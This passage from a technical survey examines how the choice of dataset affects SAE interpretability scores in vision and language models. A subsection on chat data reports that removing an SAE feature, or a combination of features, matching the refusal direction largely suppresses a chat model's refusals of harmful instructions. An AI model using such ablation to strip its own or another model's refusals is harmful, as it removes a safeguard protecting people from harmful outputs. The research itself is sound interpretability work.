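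This check is weaker than it looks, because a concept's score also depends on how common the concept is in the dataset and what the dataset calls it. If a neuron responds to horses but a dataset contains few of them, other things fill the top 0.5% of its activations and "horse" scores low. Of the 69 neurons, 18 were labelled "bus", "airplane" or "train" on Pascal, and in every case that label scored 0 on ADE20k. ADE20k seems to use the names "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" instead. If so, the scores of 0 are no evidence about what the neurons respond to. The label changes may still be real, because "autobus" was available on ADE20k and another concept scored higher.

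Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared concept vectors. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one linear classifier on ADE20k and another on Pascal to detect the concept from the layer's activations, and treated each classifier's weights as a direction. The classifiers worked well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the cosine similarity between a concept's two directions averaged only 0.087 (the main text gives 0.078, which matches the median). It ranged from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". The similarity between two random directions in the layer's 512 dimensions would typically differ from 0 by about 0.04. However, when activations are correlated, classifiers with quite different weights can make the same predictions. Running each classifier on the other dataset would show whether the two classifiers for a concept make different predictions.

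These differences probably come from the make-up of the datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, the two frequencies in the table above, so frequency alone could lower a dog neuron's F1 from 0.82 to 0.28. The images also differ in content. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show the whole room. The study doesn't separate the effects of frequency and content. It also doesn't compare two random halves of one dataset, so some of the 69 changes may be sampling noise.

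### SAEs on birds and everyday scenes

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied concept matching to SAEs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used CUB, whose labels cover 312 attributes of birds such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, whose labels cover 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. For each dataset, they trained separate SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings, using four architectures and six sizes from 128 to 4,096 features.

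For each concept, they find the feature with the highest F1, then average these scores over all concepts to get the MATCHScore. It measures how well an SAE covers the labelled concepts, so features that match nothing do not lower it. Bau and colleagues start from the neuron instead, so their procedure shows which neurons have a label.

An SAE may also split one concept between several features, such as one for grazing horses and one for horses with riders. Klotz and colleagues therefore offer a version that combines up to three features:

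1. Choose the feature that best fits the concept's labels.
2. Set aside the labelled images that this feature already covers, and choose the feature that best fits the rest.
3. Stop when adding a feature no longer raises the F1 of the whole group, which counts as active if any of its features is active.

The formula for the final score requires all the features to be active (an AND rule), but the algorithm requires only one (an OR rule). The OR rule suits a concept that consists of several subtypes, but not the paper's own example of a striped belly, which needs a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies to be active at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tests the AND rule. In one SAE, requiring five features together raised the F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. A low score for the best single feature can therefore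 mean that several features together encode the concept.

A feature can also get a high F1 by responding to something that often appears with the labelled concept. One feature that matched "sports ball" on COCO fired most strongly on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one concept. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images, in which one attribute replaces another, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which one object disappears.

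Their intervention score, the TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond. A pair counts as +1 if the features for the added concept switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise, and the average over all pairs is Δadd. The same calculation for the removed concept gives Δrem, and the score is Δadd − Δrem. Suppose an edit turns solid breasts into spotted ones. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, Δadd is 0.55. If the features for "solid" switch off in 40% and on in 10%, Δrem is −0.30, and the TAPAScore is 0.85.

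The COCO pairs involve only removals, so Δadd is set to 0 and the highest possible score is 1, compared with 2 on CUB. Raw values from the two datasets are therefore not comparable. The edits also changed the state of features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same, 21% of the time on CUB and 12% on COCO.

As controls, Klotz and colleagues scored an untrained SAE and random activations. The MATCHScore dropped clearly for both, and the TAPAScore fell to near zero. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, changed little on either dataset, so a high average is weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. An untrained SAE's MATCHScore still rises with its size, because the best of 4,096 random features fits a concept better than the best of 128. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score before comparing SAEs of different sizes.

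SAE rankings agree only partly between the two datasets. Groups of features scored higher than single features on both. With CLIP, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs matched CUB's bird concepts best with 512 and 256 features, respectively, and did worse at larger sizes, but on COCO's everyday scenes their scores held steady or kept improving. SAEs with higher matching scores tended to have higher TAPAScores on CUB, but on COCO the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features.

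Klotz and colleagues report these trends but do not report a rank correlation between the datasets. The training and evaluation data changed together, as in the comparison by Chiaburu and colleagues.

### Choosing a probe dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the data on which the model was trained. They suggest measuring this resemblance by retraining only the model's last layer, using the probe images, to reproduce the model's original predictions. The new layer agreed with the original on 75.7% of images for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal, which suggests ADE20k is closer to Places365, the model's training dataset.

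This advice makes sense for naming a feature, because the name then describes what the feature does on the model's usual inputs. It works poorly for testing the name, because animal photographs alone are unlikely to show that "zebra" is too narrow a label for the stripes feature.

It is therefore better to name features on a dataset similar to the training data and test the names on a different one. How different the test dataset should be depends on the claim. New images from the similar dataset are enough to test whether a feature detects zebras in wildlife photographs. Testing whether it detects zebras in general also requires images where other striped things are common. An SAE's training data may differ from the base model's, so a report should specify which of the two "similar" refers to.

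### Missing labels and missing features

A concept can score badly because the SAE has no feature for it or because the dataset's labels are inadequate. Bau and colleagues' human evaluation of AlexNet, an early image network, illustrates the second problem. They took neurons whose descriptions people had agreed on and asked raters whether the labels from the Broden dataset fitted. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% of Broden's labels and 82% of the descriptions written by people. In the fifth layer, the figures were 71% and 91%. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden has too few colour and texture concepts to describe most neurons in the first layer.

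Labels can also be wrong or incomplete. If annotators mark only half of the images that show a concept, a perfect feature has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Klotz and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated the features matched to "striped breast" did look striped, although some lacked that label in CUB. But they found that none of the top four images for "purple underparts" showed the attribute, and they suggest that it was too rare in the training images for the SAE to learn a feature for it.

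The quickest way to find bad labels is to look at the unlabelled images that activate a feature most strongly. A linear classifier trained on the base model's activations helps identify missing features. If it detects the concept on new images and no SAE feature does, the base model contains the information but the SAE hasn't isolated it. If the classifier fails too, either the labels are unreliable or the base model doesn't represent the concept in a simple way. Synthetic data avoids the labelling problem. *SynthSAEBench* builds its activations from 16,384 known features, so no label can be missing, though results may not hold for real activations.

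When comparing two probe datasets, only concepts that both of them label can show agreement or disagreement. The comparison can be restricted to these in four steps:

1. Match the concept names by hand, so that "bus" and "autobus" count as one concept. Combine narrower labels into a broader one only if both datasets then cover the same things.
2. Set a minimum number of labelled images per concept, and drop concepts that fall short on either dataset.
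3. Score each concept only on images that annotators checked for it. Bau and colleagues do this approximately, by using only images with at least one label of the same category, such as object or texture. A texture photograph with no object labels may still show a horse.
4. Match every feature again on both datasets using only the remaining concepts, with the same activation threshold and, for F1, the same reference frequency.

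Features whose original label is no longer on the list should be reported separately, because the datasets can't be used to test whether that label holds. For the others, comparing only the best labels can exaggerate the disagreement between datasets. Suppose "dog" is a feature's best label on the first dataset, with a calibrated F1 of 0.73. On the second, "dog" scores 0.70 and "animal" scores 0.71. The best label has changed, but "dog" fits almost as well as before. Scoring the first dataset's best label on the second dataset shows how well that label still fits.

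## Scores based on written explanations

A concept list covers only what its annotators thought to label. Autointerpretability scores avoid this limit because a language model writes a description of each feature, such as "legal terms and court case references". The evaluation dataset affects these scores in two ways: it shapes the description, and it affects how easily the activations can be predicted from that description.

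### From examples to a score

Cunningham and colleagues adapted a procedure that other researchers had developed for neurons. It has four steps:

1. Run the base model on a text collection and record the feature's activations. They used 64-token fragments from the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments that activate the feature most strongly and show five of them to a language model (GPT-4), which writes a description.
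3. Give the description to a second model (GPT-3.5), which predicts the activation at every token of ten other fragments. Five of these activate the feature strongly, and five are random fragments on which its activation varies.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The collection determines which fragments rank highest in step 2, and so what the description is about. It also supplies the random fragments in step 3. Using new fragments for the prediction helps catch a description that fits only the five examples GPT-4 saw. But the new fragments come from the same collection, so any kind of text missing from the collection is also missing from them.

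In step 3, this version also excludes random fragments in which the feature is inactive throughout, because its activation doesn't vary. The score therefore can't show when a description wrongly predicts activity in such text.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

The correlation in step 4 is the simulation score. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced detection and fuzzing in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Both replace the predicted strengths with yes-or-no answers and cost at most a fifth as much. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) added purity in *FADE*.

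| Score | Task for the language model | Calculation | Range | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly each token activates the feature | Correlation with the actual activations | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Detection | Decide which whole texts activate the feature | Share of correct answers, or AUROC | 0 to 1 | 0.5 with equal numbers of active and inactive texts |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the tokens marked in a text fit the description | Share of correct answers, or AUROC | 0 to 1 | 0.5 with equal numbers of correct and incorrect markings |
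| Purity | Rate how clearly each text expresses the description | Average precision, ranking texts by activation | 0 to 1 | Share of rated texts that express the description |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, whatever the mix of positive and negative examples. When Paulo and colleagues paired features with descriptions at random, the median score was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing, but a quarter of the detection scores were 0.58 or higher. A detection score of 0.58 for a single feature is therefore almost no evidence that its description is accurate.

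Purity reverses detection by using a feature's activations to predict which texts express its description. A feature scores well if the texts that activate it most strongly are the ones that express the description. A language model rates each text 0 (not expressed), 1 (partially expressed) or 2 (clearly expressed), and the calculation drops every text rated 1. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free prose, follows the same rule.

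Because purity is an average precision, its chance level depends on the dataset and on how researchers sample from it. In one comparison by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o gave 243,233 ratings of 0, 24,766 of 1 and 19,716 of 2. Once the 1s are dropped, 7.5% of the remaining texts express their description, so a feature with unrelated activations would score about 0.075 on a sample with that mix. If 30% of the rated texts in a second dataset contained the concept, the same feature would score about 0.3.

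The same description can get very different scores from different methods. Paulo and colleagues report that the description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Simulation required the model to identify which parts of a link activate the feature, while fuzzing only required it to distinguish marked links from marked text that was mostly not a link. Another description, of verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it named the right kind of word but was too vague about the contexts in which the word activates the feature.

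A polysemantic neuron's description can also get a high simulation score. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had the highest simulation scores. These descriptions were only slightly better than average on two of the study's other measures, and worse than average on purity. Puri and colleagues think this is because the model that wrote the descriptions had been fine-tuned on descriptions optimised for simulation.

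A score's name does not reliably indicate how it was calculated. Wang and colleagues call their detection score "average precision", but their formula gives the share of correct answers. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation at the token level, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. Comparing scores from two papers therefore requires checking the formula and the prompt.

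All four scores concern when a feature activates, not how it affects the model's output. Across the 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between interpretability and success at steering the model was only about 0.30. Some features also score low because their effects are easier to describe than the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

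### Which examples stand for the feature

A description based only on the strongest examples tends to be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that seemed, from such examples, to be about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the description also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow description scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93.

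Sampling the whole range can also fail. For another feature, a description based on the strongest examples was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89. A description based on examples from the whole range was vague, about words near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.54, barely above chance. Across more than 500 features, however, sampling the whole range gave higher scores on average. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive texts but missed more of the weakly activating texts.

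Paulo and colleagues could see this only because they scored each description on 100 inactive texts and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range. If they had tested only the strongest examples, as many studies do, the narrow descriptions would have looked fine. Van der Ben and colleagues, for instance, used the ten strongest texts as positives and ten random texts as negatives. With so few positives, changing the answer on one of them moves the AUROC by 0.05.

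The choice of dataset has a similar effect to the choice of range, because an example that ranks low in one collection may rank first in another. In a collection of television reviews, the strongest examples of the buffer feature might all be "Buffy", and the description would never mention "buffer". Sampling the whole range helps only if the collection contains both kinds of example.

### Dogs, wolves and easy negatives

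For example, an image feature might respond equally strongly to dogs and wolves and to nothing else. In a general photograph collection, dogs are common and wolves are very rare, so the feature's strongest examples all show dogs. A captioning model first turns each photograph into text, and the language model then describes the feature as "dog". The table shows how this description performs on three test sets, assuming the language model makes no mistakes.

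| Test set | Detection (AUROC) | Purity | Chance level of purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dogs, 50 random photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 dogs, 50 wolves, 100 random photographs | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50 dogs, 50 wolves | Undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the first test set, the description is perfect. On the second, it misses half of the photographs that activate the feature, so detection falls to 0.75. On the third, purity is at chance because the activations don't separate dogs from wolves. Detection is undefined on this set, since every photograph activates the feature, leaving no negatives.

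Random sampling is unlikely to produce the second or third test set. If wolves make up 0.1% of the collection, ten random photographs have a 1% chance of including a wolf, and 100 have about a 10% chance. Even then, a detection test that draws its negatives only from inactive photographs could include the wolves only as positives, because they activate the feature.

Purity can also miss the texts about wolves. A language model might reasonably decide that a wolf partially expresses "dog" and rate the text 1, in which case the calculation drops it and the score returns to 1.00. This could be common, since GPT-4o gave more 1s than 2s in the comparison above. A purity score should therefore be reported with the number of dropped texts and their activations. If many of these texts activate the feature strongly, the description is probably too narrow or the ratings too strict.

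The opposite mistake, a description that is too broad, needs different examples to detect. Suppose the feature responds to dogs but not to wolves, and the description is "dogs and similar animals". The description again scores 1.00 against random photographs. Using wolves as negatives would reveal the mistake, because they fit the description but don't activate the feature here.

Puri and colleagues found a real case of this kind. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Purity was high, probably because few of the weakly activating texts mentioned a belt in any other sense. The error showed up in another of their measures, clarity. A language model writes new texts from the description, and clarity compares the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on random natural texts. Clarity equals |2 × AUROC − 1|, so it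 runs from 0 at chance to 1. The new texts about belts didn't activate the feature reliably.

Paulo and colleagues explain why random negatives make an especially easy test for SAEs. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so random inactive texts are very diverse and rarely contain the word that activates the feature. This means they can't show whether the feature responds to the word in any context or only in one. The problem grows as SAEs get wider and their features more specific.

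They suggest using the SAE itself to find harder negatives. The features whose decoder directions are closest to that of the feature being tested probably respond to related things, so texts that activate those neighbours but not the feature itself make good counterexamples. For a dog feature, a neighbour might respond to wolves. This method can bias comparisons between SAEs, because features in a wider SAE are likely to have closer neighbours and so would be tested on harder negatives. Using the same negatives for both SAEs avoids this.

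### When activating examples are scarce

Scoring a feature requires enough activating examples to write a description and test it, and the number available depends on the dataset. Cunningham and colleagues skip a feature if its activation varies on fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. Of the 258 Pythia-160M features that activated at all in van der Ben and colleagues' sample of the Pile, only 143 had ten activating texts.

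Paulo and colleagues compared how often features activate on two text collections, using an SAE with 131,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 9B. They first processed 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web text collection, in pieces of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of a layer's features never activated and 30% activated no more than 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 1% and 15%. Using pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, reduced the share of features that never activated on RedPajama-v2 from 15% to 5%.

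In an SAE with 16,000 features on the same model, only about 10% of features activated fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2, a smaller share than in the wider SAE. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the wider SAE had learned more features specific to its training data. Requiring a minimum number of examples therefore excludes a larger share of the wider SAE's features, and those may be the ones least likely to generalize to new data.

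The median detection score was 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile. Each median includes only the features that activated on that dataset. Paulo and colleagues conclude that active features are about equally interpretable on both.

Scarcity also complicates the choice between random and strongly activating test examples. Cunningham and colleagues usually mix the two, which they call top-and-random scoring. This could make the test too easy, since strong activations stand out from weak ones, so they repeated the scoring with random fragments alone. Scores fell considerably, but SAE features still outscored the alternatives, especially in early layers.

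Cunningham and colleagues regard random fragments as the better test in principle, provided that the sample is large. Their sample contained ten fragments of 64 tokens each. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample of that size has only about a 6% chance of including an active token, and the correlation is undefined if it includes none. Choosing only fragments on which the activation varies solves this problem, but most of these fragments contain only weak activations.

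Weak activations lower the correlation even when the description is equally good. Suppose the predictions are off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the actual activations have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

s / √(s² + 1)

The score is 0.95 when the test includes strong examples and s = 3, but 0.45 when it includes only weak ones and s = 0.5. A concept's frequency in the dataset then affects the score directly, because a collection full of court rulings will supply strong activations of a legal feature even in random fragments.

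The bias varies between units. SAE features are active less often than the neurons and other directions in the comparison, so random-only scoring probably understates their advantage, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Their features scored highest under both methods, which makes the ranking more credible, but a top-and-random score of 0.4 still isn't comparable with a random-only score of 0.4.

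### From the BERT experiments to SAEs

The concern that a description may hold on only one dataset predates SAE research. In the BERT experiments by Bolukbasi and colleagues, human annotators carried out step 2, which language models now do. They linked neuron 221 to songs when the text came from Quora but to history when it came from Wikipedia.

Bolukbasi and colleagues blame both the geometry of BERT's activation space and the text collections, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences possible in English. A larger sample of Quora questions would therefore not have revealed the historical pattern. A test on new Quora questions would not have revealed it either, and could easily have confirmed the description about songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any hypothesis about a unit on several datasets.

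Later SAE work kept one part of this study, the comparison with random directions. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features scored far higher than random directions in early layers but had little advantage in the final layer. The raw units of the activations they studied scored no better than random directions, which agrees with the BERT result for neurons. This comparison answers the objection that any direction would look meaningful, but it doesn't show that a feature's description holds on other datasets.

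Testing on several collections has not become routine. *Group-SAE* (2024), which trains one SAE for a group of similar layers, is typical. It scores 64 random features per SAE, using only the Pile. Puri and colleagues wrote their descriptions on the training part of the Pile and scored them on the test part, so the test examples were new but came from the same kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues used four collections to study reliability but wrote a new description on each, so their scores don't show how well a description from one collection works on another.

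### Testing a fixed description on a second dataset

The most direct test is to write the description on one dataset, leave it unchanged and score it on another. The result is a transfer score. It belongs beside the within-dataset score, which uses new examples from the dataset on which the language model wrote the description. Doing this in both directions gives four numbers. For the invented stripes feature, the detection scores might be:

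| Description | Scored on animal photographs | Scored on the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| "Zebra", written on the animal photographs | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| "Striped fabric", written on the catalogue | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Each description scores well on the dataset it was written for (0.97 and 0.95) but at chance on the other. Researchers who wrote a new description for each dataset would report only the two high scores and conclude that the feature is equally interpretable on both.

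Comparing scores within a column is most informative, because the test examples are the same and only the description differs. On the catalogue, "striped fabric" scores 0.95, so the 0.50 for "zebra" is due to the description. If both had scored 0.60, the catalogue's examples might be harder, or the feature might have no clear description there. Comparing scores within a row can't distinguish these possibilities.

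If a description has a low transfer score, researchers should write a new one based on examples from both datasets. "Stripes" should then score well on new examples from each. However, a good score for the new description doesn't show that the feature has one meaning. Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a description to list unrelated topics as long as it covers everything the feature responds to, so "stripes or red sale stickers" could also score well. Anyone claiming that a feature is monosemantic has to judge whether its description names one concept or several.

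For the transfer score to be comparable, the number of examples, the share that are active and the language model doing the scoring should be the same for both datasets. The active examples should cover the whole range of activations, grouped into fixed ranges taken from the first dataset. If each dataset were divided into its own tenths, the top tenth on one could be weaker than the bottom tenth on the other. If the second dataset has no examples in some of the fixed ranges, the score should cover only the ranges that both share.

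The negatives should include both random examples and similar ones, with separate scores for each. A score of 0.98 on random negatives and 0.60 on similar ones would indicate that the description identifies the general subject but not what sets the feature apart. Similar negatives can come from the SAE's neighbouring features, or from searching the second dataset for examples that match the description and keeping those that don't activate the feature. The share of matching examples that do activate the feature shows how often the description is right when it applies.

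The evaluation should also use several random samples from each dataset. A feature with too few activating examples in the second dataset has no transfer score, but generated examples, like those in the clarity measure, can partly substitute for the missing ones. If texts written from the description activate the feature strongly, the feature still works as described and the dataset lacks the concept. If they don't, the description may be wrong, or the generated texts may be too unlike natural ones to test it.

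## Separating the effect of training data from that of evaluation data

To compute a transfer score, researchers keep the SAE fixed and change only the data used to score it. In the comparisons by Chiaburu and colleagues and by Klotz and colleagues, each collection has its own SAE, so the training data change as well. A gap between two scores could then mean that one SAE learned clearer features from its collection, or that any SAE would score higher on one of the collections.

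### Two training sets, two evaluation sets

Researchers can separate the effects of training data and evaluation data with a crossed design, in which they score every SAE on every dataset. With two image collections, they train one group of SAEs on each. The SAEs within a group differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. The researchers then score each SAE on new images from both collections. This takes twice as much scoring as the usual comparison but no extra training runs.

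The table gives invented monosemanticity scores for the animal photographs and the shop catalogue. Each score is adjusted for the uniform level and averaged over three seeds.

| | Scored on animals | Scored on catalogue | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on animals | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Trained on catalogue | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Column average | 0.66 | 0.48 | |

The training effect is the difference between the row averages, 0.59 − 0.55 = 0.04. The evaluation effect is the difference between the column averages, 0.66 − 0.48 = 0.18. The interaction measures how much the gap between the columns changes from one row to the other:

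(0.72 − 0.46) − (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.16

On animals, the SAEs trained on animals score 0.12 higher than the others, and on the catalogue, the SAEs trained on the catalogue score 0.04 higher. The average advantage of SAEs trained on the evaluation dataset is therefore 0.08, which is half of the interaction.

Researchers who train and score one SAE per collection get only the diagonal of the table, 0.72 and 0.50. The gap between these two scores always equals the training effect plus the evaluation effect, here 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22, because the other two scores cancel. From the diagonal alone, researchers can't work out how much each effect contributes to the gap, or how large the interaction is. Two equal scores on the diagonal could even result from two large effects with opposite signs.

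A large interaction also makes the training effect misleading on its own. SAEs trained on animals have an average advantage of 0.04, but they are clearly better on one collection and slightly worse on the other, so the average describes neither. When the interaction is large, a report should therefore give all four scores.

Some interactions between training and evaluation data come from the scale of the score. If missing labels keep every SAE from scoring much above 0.50 on the catalogue, the two groups of SAEs will have similar scores there regardless of what they learned. Scoring an SAE known to be much worse helps to detect this, because it should score well below the others on both collections.

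The seeds show how precisely the design measures each effect. These are the six SAEs behind the table:

| SAE | Animals | Catalogue | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on animals, seed 1 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.605 |
| Trained on animals, seed 2 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.575 |
| Trained on animals, seed 3 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.590 |
| Trained on catalogue, seed 1 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.580 |
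| Trained on catalogue, seed 2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.525 |
| Trained on catalogue, seed 3 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.545 |

A seed that raises one of an SAE's scores tends to raise the other, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference between them. These differences are consistent within each group, and the interaction of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.01. The averages of the two scores are less consistent, and the best SAE trained on the catalogue has a higher average than the worst one trained on animals. The training effect of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.02. Three seeds per group are therefore enough to establish the evaluation effect and the interaction in this example, but not the training effect.

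Everything else should stay the same in both groups: the base model and layer, the number of features, the sparsity, the number of training steps and the scorer. If one collection is ten times larger, the researchers should train on a sample of it that is the same size as the smaller collection. They should also use the same rule for excluding inactive features in all four cells and report the share excluded in each.

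### Chat data and the refusal direction

In 2024, researchers studying how a chatbot refuses harmful requests used a small version of this design. They trained two SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small language model, using identical settings, with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens each. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They measured how much of the variance in the model's activations each SAE explained on both kinds of text. The average number of active features is in brackets.

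| | Tested on chat | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on chat | 81.2% (57) | 74.2% (71) |
| Trained on the Pile | 75.4% (75) | 80.8% (63) |

On average, the SAEs scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the kind of text they were trained on than on the other kind. The main effects of training data and evaluation data are both below one point, while their interaction is 12.4 points. Comparing only the diagonal scores, 81.2% and 80.8%, would miss this interaction because in both cases the training and evaluation data match. Each SAE also used fewer features on its own kind of text than the other SAE did. These results measure reconstruction, not interpretability. They come from 20 texts per evaluation dataset and only one SAE per training dataset, so they give no estimate of seed noise.

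The researchers also compared how well the SAEs captured a specific concept, refusal. Earlier work had shown that one direction in activation space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. The researchers found this direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The SAE trained on chat data reconstructed it more accurately and with far fewer features than the SAE trained on the Pile, which needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

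A steering test gave the same result. For each SAE, the researchers took the feature closest to the refusal direction, removed its direction from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's feature suppressed refusals more than removing the Pile SAE's feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

Their explanation is that the Pile contains a lot of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions, so an SAE of this size gains little by using a feature to represent them. The Pile SAE's closest feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general and often fired on words such as "bomb". This feature could score well on interpretability and still be the wrong one for studying refusal.

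All the refusal tests used instructions in chat format, which favors the SAE trained on chat data. The tests show that chat data produced a better SAE for this task, but they don't show that it produces better SAEs in general. With only one SAE per dataset, some of the advantage could also come from the random seed.

### What transfers from general text to chat

A later study seems to point the other way. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on general web text, using the base versions of six language models, before companies had fine-tuned them for chat. They then moved from general text to chat in two steps:

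1. They kept the base model and switched to chat text. The variance that the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5%.
2. They kept the chat text and switched to the chat version of the model. Unexplained variance rose by another 2–3%.

SAEs trained directly on chat text and chat models did better, with a gap of about 9%, even though they used only a quarter as many training tokens. The SAEs trained on general text therefore reconstruct chat activations well, though not perfectly. Varying the text and the model separately also shows that the text mattered more. Similarly, in the 2024 experiment, an SAE trained on chat text with the base version of Qwen reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with the chat version.

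An SAE can reconstruct activations well without having a separate feature for each concept. Galichin and colleagues also looked for refusal in an SAE trained on general text for the language model Gemma-2-2B. They chose the features that were most active on harmful instructions in the chat model and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. The combination's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.30 with eight features and 0.51 with 64. Removing the 64-feature combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 1.0 to about 0.1, roughly the same effect as removing the refusal direction itself.

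This SAE therefore represented refusal across dozens of features, while the 2024 chat SAE represented much of it in one. The two studies used different models, SAE architectures and numbers of features, so the difference can't be attributed to the training data alone. If the difference does hold, a score based on the best single feature would favour the chat SAE, even though both can be used to control refusal.

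Galichin and colleagues' main finding also affects feature descriptions. They compared the base and chat versions of each model on identical text. On 13–17% of tokens, the two versions had clearly different activations (a cosine similarity below 0.9). On those tokens, only 10–50% of the features active in either version were active in both. They call this feature drift, and conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate rather than creating new ones. A description written with the base model may therefore fail on the chat model, even with the same SAE and text. A crossed design should keep the model fixed or treat it as a third factor.

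Whether a choice of training data helps or hurts can also depend on which score researchers use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares two ways of selecting training activations from the same stream of text. One picks them at random, and the other, farthest-point sampling, repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling gave higher autointerpretability scores in 79% of comparisons with equal amounts of data, but random sampling gave better reconstruction. Both kinds of SAE were tested on the same data, so these differences come from the training data. Farthest-point sampling favours large activations. In its smallest samples for Gemma-2-2B, activations were on average 29% larger than in the full stream.

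### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs trained on different datasets will not have the same features, but neither will two SAEs trained on the same dataset. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that saw exactly the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. The order of features within an SAE is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their features. They did this in three steps:

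1. Pair every feature of the first SAE with a different feature of the second, so that the average cosine similarity between the decoder directions is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing.
2. Repeat the pairing with the encoder weights.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, and 42% on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000. The overlap grew only slowly as more seeds were added. Among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one were missing from the other eight.

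Many features that appear in only one SAE are still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its description had a detection score of 0.85. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to punctuation marks, and its description scored 0.49. On average, features that recurred in more SAEs had higher scores. The mean score can therefore stay stable across seeds while many of the individual features change.

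Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report a figure that looks much more favourable, about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Their measure, PW-MCC, uses only the decoder directions. It pairs each direction aᵢ in one SAE with a direction a′ᵢ in the other and averages the similarities of all n pairs, ignoring their signs:

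PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|

The pairing is the one that makes this average as large as possible. A value of 0.80 is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features are shared. Some invented cases show how far apart the two numbers can be, even when both use only decoder directions:

| Similarity of the matched pairs | PW-MCC | Share of pairs at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
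| All 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Half 1.00, half 0.60 | 0.80 | 50% |
| All 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |

Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule can lower the share of matching features further, because it requires the encoder weights to match too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, one trained on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. The decoder and encoder pairings agreed for 67% of the features, but the average decoder similarity was 0.45 and only 2% of the features met the 0.7 rule. When the smaller training set was 50 million tokens instead of 5 million, 29% met it.

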